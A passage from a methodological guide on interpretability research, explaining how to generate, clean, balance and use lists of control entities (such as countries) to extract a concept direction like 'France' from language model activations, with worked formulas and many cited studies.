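Calibration requires access to the generator's probabilities, which rules it out for many commercial models.

### Examples of what to leave out

A request can also include negative seeds, examples of what the user doesn't want. Huang, Xie and colleagues object that the user has to predict every way the list could go wrong. Someone who wants female tennis players can give male tennis players as negative seeds, but the list might wrongly include female footballers instead. Their program therefore builds the sets of negative examples automatically. When the seeds are countries, it uses word vectors to find groups that stand in the same relation to several of them, as Brisbane does to Australia and Hamburg to Germany, and expands these groups alongside the list of countries.

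Li and colleagues used negative seeds for finer distinctions, with categories such as countries with low incomes outside South America. They scored each list by

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{MAP} + 100 - \text{NegMAP}}{2}$$

where MAP is mean average precision for the wanted entries and NegMAP is the same measure for the unwanted ones. A list with neither kind of entry scores 50, so that is the number to compare results with. Their program, built on LLaMA 7B, averaged 67.9. Without the step that moved entries resembling the negative seeds down the list, it averaged 67.3. When the model could write any name instead of only names from a fixed vocabulary, the average fell to 56.5.

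The fixed vocabulary contributed far more than the negative seeds. This supports checking generated names against a reference list, even one that covers more than the category. Li and colleagues also tested a late-2023 version of GPT-4 without a fixed vocabulary and found that it invented mobile phone brands.

In another of their examples, the seeds were Guinea, Libya, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and the intended category was low-income countries. The model inferred "African countries" and listed Seychelles, a high-income country. Saint Vincent is in the Caribbean, so the inferred category did not fit all the seeds. This is another reason to state the category in the request.

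All these programs use models that are far out of date, so their error rates are a poor guide to how a current generator would perform. A current one would probably make few mistakes with countries. The programs' mistakes are more useful as a list of things to check, especially in open categories, which have no official list to reveal an error.

### An order for cleaning the list

The steps below start with what a program can do and end with the most demanding work. The researcher should complete all but the last step before looking at any activations.

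1. **Save the raw list.** Make all changes in a copy, and record the reason for every deletion.
2. **Merge spellings.** Map each name to a code or a standard form, keep one entry per code, and use the same style of name throughout.
3. **Compare with an official list, if there is one.** This removes cities, continents, former states and invented names all at once. It also shows which members are missing, which no check of the existing entries can do.
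4. **Delete aliases, parts and wholes of the target.** Start with a handwritten list for the target, because a general list of countries won't contain "the Hexagon".
5. **Ask a second model about each entry separately.** The useful questions are whether it meets the membership test, whether it is another name for the target, whether one contains the other, and whether the name has another common meaning. "Unsure" should be a permitted answer. A model from a different developer is less likely to repeat the generator's mistakes, though both may have learned the same errors from similar texts.
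6. **Fix ambiguous names through the frame.** Add a word such as "country" to every prompt, including the target's. Delete only the names that the subject model still misreads.
7. **Have a person decide the rest.** This includes borderline cases such as Taiwan, the entries marked "unsure", and a random sample of those that passed. If none of 60 sampled entries is wrong, the error rate in the list is probably below 5% (the 95% upper bound is about 3 divided by the sample size).
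8. **Replace what is missing.** If too few entries remain, generate more with the same prompt and put them through the same steps.
9. **Check for outliers after recording the activations.** Removing entry $j$ from a list of $m$ controls changes the difference in means by $(a_j - \bar a)/(m-1)$, where $\bar a$ is the average of the whole list. The entries farthest from the average therefore have the most influence and deserve a second look.

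The last step should lead to a deletion only if the entry breaks a rule that already existed. Belgium may be an outlier because the model represents it much like France, but it is still a country, so it stays on the list.

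## Lists that over-represent some members

A list of control countries can contain only real countries, with no duplicates, and still give a misleading France direction. If fifteen of the twenty countries listed are in Europe, the subtraction removes most of "Europe" along with "country". If all twenty are world powers, it removes whatever the model represents about world powers. Checking the entries one at a time won't reveal this, because each entry is correct. The problem arises whenever the generator selects which members to include, as it always does for open categories.

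### Which member a model names first

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) measured how language models choose among equally good answers. Each of the 96 prompts asked for one member of a category, as in "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Nearly all of the 105 models, from more than twenty developers, answered every prompt eight times. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of answers. "Oak" accounted for 95% of the trees and "hammer" for 95% of the tools. In the median category, the most common answer made up 58%.

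Models that avoided the most common answer mostly agreed on a second one. When they named a condiment other than ketchup, 91% of the answers were "mustard". Asking for something less obvious added little variety. When Parikh asked an earlier panel of 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were "durian", and three fruits made up 84%.

Word frequency only partly explains which members a generator over-represents, so a researcher can't predict them from word counts. Within a category, more frequent words tended to be given as answers more often, but the most common answer was the most frequent word in only 14 of the 96 categories. For example, "carrot" made up 92% of the vegetable answers, although "potato" is the more common word.

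To see whether people are as predictable as models, Parikh used category production norms. Psychologists compile these by asking many people to list members of a category and recording how often and how early each member comes up. In 18 of 20 shared categories, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's first answers. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's first answers. Parikh cautions that this is not a matched experiment, because the people, US undergraduates in about 2004, listed as many members as they could, while the models gave one word.

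Countries were an exception. In the norms, 66% of people named the United States first. The models named it twice in 820 answers. Their other answers included Japan, France and Canada, and the most common country made up only 31% of answers. The instruction to use one word may partly explain this, since "United States" is two words, although a model could have answered "America".

The census shows which members come first, but not what a list of twenty would contain, since oak can't make up 95% of such a list. The members that come first will probably appear in almost any generated list, while the rarely named ones may appear only if the list is long.

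### What longer lists look like

In *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Paris-Colombo, Cabral-Carvalho and Toro-Hernández (2026) compared lists of animals from 82 people with lists of similar length from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. To make the models' lists more varied, they told each model to answer as a person with one of 30 occupations. They turned every animal into an embedding vector and measured its cosine distance from the average vector for its list.

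The animals on the models' lists were closer together than those on people's lists, by 0.016 to 0.058 depending on the model. Consecutive animals were also closer together on the models' lists. Some temperature settings brought a model to the human level on one measure, but none did so on all of them. Tightly clustered controls share more than their category, so the subtraction may remove more than the researcher intended.

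Long lists also tend to group names by theme. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for 200 names of fictional cities. Numbers 66 to 69 were Springdale, Summerwind, Autumnwood and Winterfell, and another run consisted of 18 places from the video game The Sims 4. Nearly the whole list divided into runs like these, though Gemini itself divided it. Blumer and colleagues add that newer models sometimes split a list of 50 into five themed groups of ten without being asked, but they don't say how often. A researcher who keeps only the first twenty names of such a list may get names from just two or three themes.

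An older study, *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025), found less agreement between models. It asked 365 Italian speakers and eight open models to list types of 187 everyday things, such as dogs and orchids. Even the best model shared only 24% of its five most readily produced types with people. For dogs, people's top five included the dachshund and the chihuahua, while the model's included the beagle and the Siberian husky.

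The lists also varied from model to model, unlike those in Parikh's census. The difference could be due to the older and mostly smaller models, the use of Italian or the narrower categories. In specialised categories, a model could name many more members than people did. Llama 3.1 70B named 26 real types of orchid, while people named five. This suggests that asking for a long list can produce less typical members, at least in categories that are well covered in writing.

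### Which countries appear most

Faisal and Anastasopoulos (2023), in *Geographic and Geopolitical Biases of Language Models*, found a skew towards powerful countries in much older models such as GPT-2 and BLOOM. They had the models generate roughly 112,000 sentences per setting and linked the names in them to countries. The ten most frequent countries accounted for a larger share of the generated text than of the news articles used for comparison. France came fifth in GPT-2's text and second in BLOOM's.

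*Location Not Found* (2026) tested models on questions whose answers depend on the place and found a similar bias. When several local answers were valid, a preference for the American one accounted for 8.7% of responses on average. Among places that share a language, representation rose by 0.19 points on the study's scale for each tenfold increase in population.

This preference for American answers contrasts with the near-absence of the United States from the census, so the skew evidently depends on the task. Counting the regions on the actual list is therefore safer than assuming a particular bias.

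Lists built from web statistics instead of a language model can also be unbalanced. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) counted country names in the captions of a large image collection and found that English-speaking and industrialised countries were over-represented, and countries in Africa, South America and Southeast Asia under-represented, relative to their populations.

### How the mix changes the direction

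The earlier invented example, with France at (4, 2, 1) and Germany at (4, 2, 0), shows how much the mix of regions in a list can change the direction. The last column compares each direction with the direction from a list without European countries.

| European share of the controls | France minus the average | Germany's score as a share of France's | Cosine with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
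| None | (0, 2, 1) | 80% | 1.00 |
| A quarter | (0, 1.5, 1) | 75% | 0.99 |
| Half | (0, 1, 1) | 67% | 0.95 |
| Three quarters | (0, 0.5, 1) | 50% | 0.80 |
| All | (0, 0, 1) | 0% | 0.45 |

The cosine similarity of 0.45 is $1/\sqrt{5}$, rounded, which corresponds to an angle of about 63 degrees. Two researchers could get directions this far apart even if every item on both of their lists were a real country. If they then disagreed about whether the model represents France and Germany similarly, the difference between their lists could be enough to explain the disagreement.

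The table also shows that a moderate skew does little harm here. The cosine between the directions from a list that is a quarter European and one that is half European is 0.98. The direction changes quickly only when nearly all the controls share a property with the target. Lists are less likely to be that skewed by continent than by a property nobody thought to check, such as being rich or having a coastline.

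Themes have a second effect, which is to make a list less informative than its length suggests. Suppose that $m$ controls come in runs of $b$, and that the concept-specific parts have a cosine of $\rho$ within a run and zero between runs. If those parts are equally long, their average is as long as the average of

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(b-1)\rho}$$

unrelated controls. Twenty controls in runs of five, with $\rho = 0.5$, are worth fewer than seven. By the formula used earlier for contamination from the controls, the cosine between the difference in means and France's own part falls from 0.98 to 0.93.

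### Frequency, tokens, articles and knowledge

A skewed list can also differ from the target in ways unrelated to region or theme. Four of these nuisance differences are common enough to check for every time.

Frequency in the training text affects how models represent words. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work on BERT in which rare words occupied distinct and less diverse regions of the embedding space. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) summarises research that found shorter embeddings for frequent tokens than for rare ones. If "France" is much more frequent than the control names, the difference in means at the name's own token will probably reflect the difference in frequency. Averaging over many rare names won't cancel this effect if rarity changes their representations in similar ways. These findings concern embeddings, so they don't show how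 much of the effect reaches a later token, such as a colon at the end of the prompt.

The number of tokens in a name matters because a longer name moves everything after it to a later position and changes what the name's last token has to represent. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Do I Know This Entity?* that early attention heads in Gemma 2 merge a name into its last token. Before this merging, the last token of "Sri Lanka" may mostly reflect "Lanka", while the token for "France" probably represents the whole name from the start.

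Some country names take an article, such as the Netherlands, the Philippines and the Gambia. The article adds a word to "Tell me about the Netherlands", but without it the prompt is ungrammatical, which the model may also represent. One or two such names in a list of twenty have a small effect, but if the target is the Netherlands, the effect of the article enters the direction at full weight.

The last difference is how much information the model encodes about each entity. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that a linear map better approximates how a model computes a factual relation when the relation's terms occur more often in the training text. The model may represent facts such as the capital or language of a rarely mentioned country differently from the same facts about France. The subtraction would then compare a detailed representation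 with a sparse one.

### When the France direction is mostly fame

A famous target and obscure controls differ in all of these respects, except perhaps the article. The difference between their means can then be a direction for fame, with France at the famous end.

Suppose the example has a fourth axis for fame. France is at (4, 2, 1, 3), Japan is at (4, 0, 0, 3), and the controls are small European states such as Andorra and San Marino at (4, 2, 0, 0). France minus the controls is (0, 0, 1, 3). Used as a detector, this direction gives France a score of 10, Japan 9 and Andorra 0. It looks excellent when tested against only small states, but it mainly detects fame, which makes up 90% of its squared length. Adding more small states to the controls doesn't fix this, because they aren't famous either.

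Models represent something like this axis. Ferrando and colleagues sorted basketball players, films, cities and songs by whether a Gemma 2 model could recall facts about them. They found sparse-autoencoder features that were active almost only on known names, or almost only on unknown ones, across all four types. Strengthening the "unknown" feature in the 2B chat model made it refuse nearly every question about made-up or obscure entities. Strengthening the "known" feature made it refuse slightly less often, and in one example it invented facts about a player who doesn't exist.

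Steering with a direction that also encodes fame could therefore change how readily a model answers, and a researcher might mistakenly attribute the change to France. The risk is greatest for people, films and towns, because a model may have no information about the obscure ones. Current models probably recognise all 193 members of the United Nations, so countries differ only in how much information a model has about them.

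*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) describes an early phase of training in which models asked to compare two entities tend to pick the one they have seen more often, regardless of which is correct.

A language model's tendency to list famous members can be useful when the target is also famous. A list with Germany, Japan and Brazil is closer to France in fame than a random draw from the world's countries, which will include places like Nauru and the Comoros. If the target is the Comoros, the same list produces a direction for obscurity.

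### Sampling and stratifying

The simplest way to keep the generator from choosing the controls is to draw them at random from a complete list. For an open category, the closest equivalent is to generate several hundred members, clean and shuffle the list, and draw from it. Shuffling breaks up the themes, but it can't add members that the generator never named. A random draw also includes many obscure members, which widens the gap in fame between the controls and a famous target.

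Stratified sampling divides the list into groups and draws a set number from each. By the United Nations' statistical regions, 42 of the 192 countries other than France are European. A proportional sample of 40 would have 11 from Africa, 10 from Asia, 9 from Europe, 7 from the Americas and 3 from Oceania.

Stratifying by region alone is only slightly better than drawing at random. A random list of twenty countries will usually contain between one and eight European ones, and in the invented example, the directions from those two extremes have a cosine of 0.98. Stratifying is still worthwhile because it takes almost no effort and protects short lists from an unlucky draw. Its main drawback is that someone has to choose the groups, and a list balanced by continent may still be unbalanced by wealth or language.

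Regional groups also only approximate location if it is continuous, as Nava and Wyart treat it. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) found that even context-independent word vectors track the latitude and longitude of places.

Popularity can define the groups too. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a search tool on 1,000 entities, chosen by the number of hyperlinks to them so that the sample covered rare, middling and popular ones. Choosing controls this way ensures that some are as well known as the target, but making the average control as well known requires matching.

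### Matching and reweighting

Matching keeps only the controls that resemble the target on the nuisance differences. To match frequency, the researcher can count each name in the subject model's training text, if it is public, or in another large collection, and keep names whose counts are within, say, a factor of three of the count for "France". Counts for names like "Turkey" and "Georgia" need care because they include the words' other meanings. To match token count, the researcher has to use the subject model's own tokenizer and count the name's tokens within the prompt, because a preceding space can change how the name splits.

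Matching on tokens also partly matches on frequency, since tokenizers tend to give common words their own token. Both kinds of matching reduce the number of controls. If ten countries remain, the cosine with France's own part is at most 0.95 by the earlier formula, compared with 0.98 for twenty.

Matching controls on frequency can also unbalance the list in other ways. The countries that English text mentions as often as France are mostly large, rich or powerful, and many are European. Subtracting them removes much of what the model represents about France as a power, including its nuclear weapons and its permanent seat on the Security Council. Some of that is surely part of the concept of France. A researcher who isn't sure whether to include it can compute one direction with matched controls and another with all countries. A large difference between the two suggests that fame or power matters.

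Reweighting keeps the whole list but counts some controls more than others. With weights $w_j$ that sum to one, the direction becomes

$$v = a_F - \sum_j w_j\, a_j$$

The researcher chooses the weights so that the weighted list has the desired share of each region, or the same average log frequency as "France". Weighting adds noise, because a few controls may carry most of the weight. The list then acts like one with $1/\sum_j w_j^2$ equally weighted controls. Suppose fifteen of twenty controls are European and the researcher wants them to count for a quarter of the total. Each European country gets a weight of 1/60 and each of the others gets 3/20, so the list acts like one with fewer than nine equally weighted controls. Weights also can't make up for a kind of control that is missing from the list. If no control is as frequent as "France", no set of positive weights will raise the average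 to its frequency.

### Pooling several generators

Combining lists from several models averages out the preferences on which the models differ but keeps the ones they share, and Parikh found that they share many. Using only each model's most frequent answer, Parikh calculated how many equally common answers would be as varied as the actual ones. In the 14 categories with full human data, this number was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for people. A second or third model may therefore contribute mostly the same names.

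The choice of generators makes some difference. Models from the same family shared more of their rare answers than chance would predict, so it is better to combine models from different developers. Lightly trained or role-playing models gave more unusual answers than the main assistants, but some were wrong. Phi-4 was the most extreme, with 32% of its answers given by no other model. In a hand-checked sample of 22 of these, 15 were valid. Adding such a model makes the list more varied, but the list then needs more cleaning.

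Raising the temperature is not a reliable substitute, because the setting apparently has no effect on some models. When Parikh requested a temperature of zero, answers from 47 of the 105 models varied as much as before.

Each member of a pooled list should count once, however many generators named it. If the generators' lists overlap too much, dividing the category as described earlier, for example into tropical trees, conifers and fruit trees, helps more than pooling. Each part's list will still over-represent some members, but these will differ between parts, and the researcher decides how much each part contributes.

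## Turning the list into prompts and a measurement

Suppose 40 control countries remain after cleaning and balancing. To compare them with France, a researcher has to put all 41 names into text, either by inserting each name into the same templates or by collecting separate sentences about each country.

### Templates or separate sentences

A template is a sentence with a slot, such as "My cousin has just moved to ___", so the rest of the wording stays the same for every country. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses the template "a ___ is ___". Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied 100 subjects for each concept, and each subject appears once with each of two opposite words, as in "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad".

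But templates don't fit every word. For colours, the template in that study becomes "a ___ is dressed in ___" if the subject is a person, presumably because "a chef is blue" would be odd. Similarly, "The king of ___ gave a speech" works for Spain but not for France, which has no king, and a direction derived from such prompts might partly represent whether the sentence makes sense. The safest templates could be true of any country. The slot also has to include the article for names like "the Netherlands".

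Separate sentences can suit each country and are closer to the text a model normally reads, but they also differ in topic and style. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) uses a dataset with about 700 sentences for each of seven everyday concepts, including church and football. It contrasts each concept's sentences with 700 random ones from the other six. Sentences about football probably also mention teams and goals, so the contrast will partly capture sport in general. Steering still worked. When Gemma 2 2B was steered with an existing method, a judge model found the intended concept in 71% of its texts, compared with 2% without steering. But the same procedure could produce a France direction that largely represents wine and cathedrals.

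Generated text can also contain accidental patterns. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives an example from image generation. If the prompts for "young" mostly describe women and the prompts for "old" mostly describe men, steering a picture towards old age also changes the person's gender.

Templates are therefore the better choice for building a France direction. Separate sentences are more useful afterwards, to check whether the direction also works on ordinary text.

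### Two pipelines for matched text

Two studies from 2026 try to combine natural text with close matching. *What are They Thinking?* starts from 30,000 reusable "templates", which are passages of one to three sentences from old books, with no slots to fill. GPT-4o removed passages that were incomplete or weren't about people. For each concept, one instance of GPT-4o rewrites a passage so that the concept is present, and another rewrites it so that the concept is absent. Both are told to keep the sentence structure. In one passage, a Miss Anstice wants "the girls" to understand something. For ambition, the positive version has Jake aiming for a million followers, and the negative version has Sarah needing her followers to see something.

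GPT-4o then labels every text again, using a prompt that the researchers refined until it was more than 90% accurate on at least 360 hand-labelled examples. The researchers keep only pairs with opposite labels, which leaves between 8,296 and 15,350 examples for each of four concepts.

The matching worked less well than these precautions suggest. Linear probes detected ambition in Llama 3 8B with about 90% accuracy, but a probe on the average of the token embeddings, before the first layer, already reached 87%. Word choice alone therefore predicts most of the labels. When the researchers shuffled the training labels, accuracy fell to about 50%. This suggests that the probes depend on a real link between activations and labels, but it can't show whether that link comes from word choice, because shuffling also breaks the link between words and labels.

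Dixon and colleagues have Claude Sonnet 5 write triples, each with a neutral beginning, a completion that expresses the concept and a completion that doesn't. For example, "she looked out the window and saw an elegant tall" continues with either "striding giraffe" or "soaring cloud". The request has four main rules:

- The beginning must not hint at the concept.
- Each completion has one to six words.
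- The two completions match as closely as possible in length, grammatical role, register and topic.
- The negative completion is neutral, not the opposite of the concept, unless no neutral option exists.

The researchers checked all 507 triples by hand.

This format is easy to adapt to countries. A generator can write beginnings such as "Last year my cousin moved to", and a program can complete each one with "France" and with each of the 40 controls. The beginnings vary like natural text, while the two sides differ only in the country name.

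Dixon and colleagues also compared paired and unpaired signals using gradients instead of activations. Here, a gradient is the change in the model's weights that would most increase a completion's probability. They measured the cosine similarity between gradients for the concept completions, for the control completions, and for the difference within each triple.

Such similarities are hard to interpret as a test of pairing, because features shared by all completions, such as being short English phrases, make the unpaired gradients more similar but cancel in the differences. Low similarity among the differences would therefore not count against pairing. The results also may not carry over to activations. For toxicity, Dixon and colleagues ranked texts once by a gradient-based score and once by their alignment with the activation difference from the same triples, and the two rankings had a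 correlation of only 0.32.

### Where to read the activation

The researcher next chooses which token's activation to use. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses the last token of the prompt, with about 50 pairs of prompts per behaviour. Lindsey similarly uses the colon after "Tell me about France". By that point the model has read the whole name, and if the template adds the same ending after every name, the token is the same for all countries.

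The last token of a long prompt may contain little information about the name. *NER Retriever* (2025) describes a search tool that uses activations to find names of a given type. Its R-precision was 0.19 with the last token of the name and 0.03 with a marker at the end of the text. R-precision is the share of correct results among the first $R$, where $R$ is the number of correct results that exist. The drop would probably be smaller for a short prompt like "Tell me about France", where the name is the only topic.

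Reading the last token of the name itself is common, but it assumes that this token represents the whole name. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested this by having models reproduce a name from that token's activation alone. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names. When they also gave Phi-2 the original text, its score rose from 64% to 93%. They conclude that the last token doesn't generally store the whole name. For example, "France", a single token, is much easier to recover than "Mandelbrot", which has four.

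This is a strict test, because a model could represent the right person without being able to spell his name. The wrong answers were often close in meaning to the right one. A name's frequency in the training text also mattered more than its token count. Still, the test suggests a systematic difference between a famous one-token target and rarer controls with several tokens.

Another option is to average the activations over the name's tokens, as *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* does with the prompt "Here is a word:". Morand and colleagues found that such averages made names easier to recover. But the activations for a name's first tokens can't contain information about the tokens that follow, such as "Lanka" after "Sri". An average of several different vectors also tends to be shorter than a single vector, so the vector for "France" may differ from the one for "Papua New Guinea"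 simply because "France" is a single token.

*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) averages activations over all tokens of the prompt. This is risky when names differ in length. Suppose a template has four tokens, and each token of a name contributes equally to "country". With "France", which is one token, the template has a weight of 4/5 in the average and the name has 1/5. With a three-token name, the weights are 4/7 and 3/7. Subtracting the second average from the first leaves 0.23 of the template and −0.23 of "country", so the France direction points away from "country". The start-of-text marker can make this worse, since in many models its activation is far larger than those of other tokens.

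Averaging also dilutes the concept in longer texts. *What are They Thinking?* found that averages worked better than the last token at most layers on short examples. But in 32-sentence stories with two sentences expressing ambition, the running average no longer showed where those two sentences were.

For countries, a token shared by all prompts and placed soon after the name is probably the best default. The researcher can also record the name's last token and repeat the analysis there. If the two positions lead to different conclusions, they can next try using only controls with the same number of tokens as the target.

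When a name has more than one meaning, the words after it may be needed to tell which is meant, as in "Jordan signed the treaty". The model can't use those words when it computes the activation for "Jordan". *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) solves this by giving the model the sentence twice and reading the activation at the name's second occurrence.

### From 1,025 prompts to one direction

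With 25 templates, the 41 countries give 41 × 25 = 1,025 prompts. Write $a_{i,t}$ for the activation on country $i$ in template $t$. The first step is to average over the templates within each country, and the second is to average over the controls:

$$\bar a_i = \frac{1}{25}\sum_{t=1}^{25} a_{i,t}, \qquad v = \bar a_F - \frac{1}{40}\sum_{j=1}^{40} \bar a_j$$

When every country appears in every template, averaging all 1,000 control prompts at once gives the same result as averaging within each country first. The results can differ when countries have unequal numbers of prompts, as they often do with separate sentences. If Germany has 200 sentences and the other 39 controls have 25 each, Germany makes up 17% of the pooled average, instead of the 2.5% that every country gets when each is averaged first. If a template fails for one country, it is best to drop it for all of them, because otherwise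 its wording no longer cancels out.

How many controls and templates are enough depends on what varies. Suppose each activation is the sum of a part $g_i$ that the name contributes in every template, a part $h_t$ from the template, and an interaction $e_{i,t}$ between the two. The template parts cancel. If the control names vary around the category's average with a typical size of $\sigma_g$, and the interactions have a typical size of $\sigma_e$, then the expected squared error of $v$ with $m$ controls and $T$ templates is

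$$\left(\frac{\sigma_g^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{mT}\right) + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{T}$$

The bracket is the error in the average of the controls, and the last term is the error in the average for France. The formula treats controls and templates as independent random draws. The table gives the square root of each part for $\sigma_g = \sigma_e = 1$.

| Controls | Templates | Prompts | Error from the controls | Error from France |
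|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 11 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 25 | 275 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 25 | 1,025 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 160 | 25 | 4,025 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 100 | 4,100 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

Going from 10 to 40 controls halves the error from the controls, because that error shrinks with the square root of their number. It doesn't reduce the error from France, which is still a single country in 25 templates. Adding templates does, because France's odd interactions with particular templates average out. In this example, once there are 40 controls, quadrupling the templates lowers the total error more than quadrupling the controls.

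Peculiarities that the word "France" has in every prompt, such as being short and very common, are part of $g_F$. The formula doesn't count them as error, and only matched controls can remove them.

Pairing reduces the error by cancelling the effect of the wording. If the controls used 25 templates of their own, the squared error would grow by $2\sigma_h^2/T$, where $\sigma_h$ is the typical size of the template parts. With $\sigma_h = 3$, the total error for 40 controls and 25 templates would rise from 0.26 to 0.89.

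Adding examples seems to help little after the first few dozen. When Dixon and colleagues used their triples to recognise toxic text, gains became small after about 32. They also compared 32 and 1,024 contrasting pairs for steering models towards true answers. With the existing steering method, the average probability Gemma 2 2B assigned to true answers rose from 0.336 without steering to 0.396 with 32 pairs and 0.400 with 1,024. On Llama 3.2 3B, the extra pairs made no difference. These scores may not reflect small errors in a direction, so they support using a few dozen templates for steering more than for making fine distinctions between countries.

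The difference between France and the controls is worth computing within each template before averaging over templates because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a researcher can then inspect each difference. A template whose difference points away from the other 24 may have an unintended reading.

To turn the direction into a number, the researcher can compute $v$ from 20 templates, scale it to length one, and use the other five to score every country by the dot product $s_i = \hat v \cdot \bar a_i$. France's distance from the controls is then

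$$z = \frac{s_F - \bar s}{\mathrm{SD}(s_1, \ldots, s_{40})}$$

where $\bar s$ is the mean of the 40 control scores and SD is their standard deviation. Repeating this with a different five templates held out each time uses all 25. Because $v$ points towards France by construction, $z$ will probably be large for France, just as it would be for any other country in its place. Whether it is unusually large is a question for the significance tests in the next section.

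### Classifiers and sparse autoencoder features

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* reports that researchers often use "difference in means" for methods related to this calculation as well. One takes the direction along which the paired differences vary most instead of their average, and another uses only one pair. A report on a France direction should therefore include the formula.

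A researcher could also train a classifier to separate France from all the other countries, which handles shared features such as "European" better than an average does. However, a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,025 points in 4,096 dimensions perfectly, whatever their labels, so perfect accuracy on the training prompts is meaningless. The classes are also unequal. With 25 France prompts and 1,000 others, a classifier that always answers "not France" is 97.6% accurate.

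Testing on unseen templates is fairer, and the AUC is a better measure because it doesn't depend on how common each class is. Using fewer dimensions also limits what a classifier can memorise. In *What are They Thinking?*, the score of the probe for ambition at layer 15 of Llama 3 8B fell from 91% to 78% with 40 numbers per activation instead of 4,096.

Even on unseen templates, the typical failure is that the classifier uses whichever difference is easiest to detect. At the name's own token, this may be the identity of the word "France", in which case a perfect score would show only that the model represents which word is in the prompt.

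With a sparse autoencoder, the researcher subtracts each feature's average activation on the controls from its activation on France and sorts the features by the difference. This favours features with large activations. A feature that averages 50 on France and 45 on the controls ranks above one that averages 4 on France and is never active on the controls, although the second is much more specific to France. Dividing by the feature's spread across the controls helps, but the spread needs a minimum value because it is zero for the many features that are never active on any control.

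The features may also be too broad, or the dictionary may have none for the target. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) compared sparse-autoencoder features with an agent that searches 26 million stored activations. The agent averages similar ones into a concept vector, removes that vector from the target activation and searches again. The agent found more of the main topics in Gemma 2 9B's activations on US Congress bills and short Wikipedia passages, while the sparse autoencoder's descriptions were often generic.

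The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the autoencoder, because the methods had to analyse an average over a whole passage, whereas researchers normally train sparse autoencoders on single tokens. But a label such as "European countries" on the top feature would be a similar problem for France. The ranking is therefore most useful for generating hypotheses about what the difference in means contains.

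### Fixing the settings on other concepts

With 32 layers, three reading positions and three methods to choose from, a researcher can run the analysis in 288 ways. If they try all of them on France and report the best, some of its success will be luck.

The choice of setting can greatly change a result. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* tested whether OLMo 3 32B could tell which of nine sentences had received an injected vector. The model was right 89.6% of the time with injection at layer 0, but only 37.7% at layer 6. The researchers say they chose their main setting after seeing results for many layers and strengths, so the 89.6% shows what the model can do under favourable conditions rather than how it usually performs.

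Wang and colleagues use one layer and one steering strength per model for all 15 target words. They chose these settings on 10% of the sentence beginnings and tested on the rest, so the test beginnings did not influence the choice. However, the same 15 words occur in both parts.

A stricter procedure is to choose the settings without using the target. For example, the researcher could take ten other countries, compute a direction for each against the remaining controls, and pick the layer and reading position where these directions work best on unseen templates. The researcher would then run the analysis on France once, with those settings.

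The concepts used for this should be of the same kind as the target. When Dixon and colleagues estimated how much each layer contributed to a concept, the middle layers contributed most for toxicity, but all layers contributed almost equally for everyday objects and for truthfulness. A layer that works well for toxicity may therefore be a poor choice for France.

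## Testing whether the signal belongs to the target

Any country scores high on its own direction, so a researcher has to rule out other explanations, such as the spelling of the name or the generator's choice of controls, before attributing France's score to the concept of France. Each of the five tests below addresses a different explanation, and they are ordered roughly from least to most laborious.

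### Controls left out of the construction

In the first test, the researcher scores held-out countries in held-out templates, none of which were used to compute the direction. This rules out a direction that separates France only from the countries on the list. The researcher can leave out one control at a time, average the other 39, and score the one left out.

For a difference in means, whether a country is on the control list matters little if the list is long. If all concept-specific parts have the same length and are at right angles to each other, a country on a list of $m$ controls scores $-1/m$ times France's score, and a country that isn't on the list scores 0. The gap between them is 2.5% of France's score with 40 controls and 20% with five.

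Holding out data matters much more when the researcher trains a probe or selects features, since both can fit accidental patterns in the data. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) picked the single neurons that best distinguished a concept. In a representative model, these neurons separated the concept from other text by about 6 standard deviations on the data used to pick them, but only about 2 on new data. For several concepts, the separation on new data was worse than for made-up concepts.

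It also helps to check which left-out countries score highest. If they are Belgium, Luxembourg and Switzerland, the direction probably contains the French language. An average over all the left-out controls would hide this.

In *From Activation to Specificity*, Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026) present BrainTRACE, a program that looks for regions of the human brain that represent a visual concept. It uses brain scans and a model that predicts the scan for a new image. A language model proposes ten concepts related to each target, such as "beach" and "wave" for "person surfing", and an image generator draws them as negative images. To test difficult cases, the main measure compares a region's average response to the target with its response to the ten negative images that activate it most.

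An earlier method had found regions by strong activation alone, and 73% of them failed this comparison. The surfing region, for example, probably responded to water, people or body pose. However, the comparison is very strict. If a brain location responded the same way to target and negative images, the ten highest of about ninety negatives would average roughly 1.7 standard deviations above the target images. A region can therefore respond more strongly to the target than to the negatives on average and still fail.

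Comparing with the hardest negatives also makes the test sensitive to mistakes in the list. For the targets "sky", "reflection" and "lighting contrast", some generated negatives still visibly contained the target, although a second model had checked each image for it. An outdoor scene meant to exclude the sky might show a large stretch of it. One such image among ninety would hardly change an average, but it will be among the ten hardest negatives for a region that really responds to sky. The same would happen if "French Guiana" or "the French Republic" remained among the test controls for France.

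### Accurate probes that never saw the target

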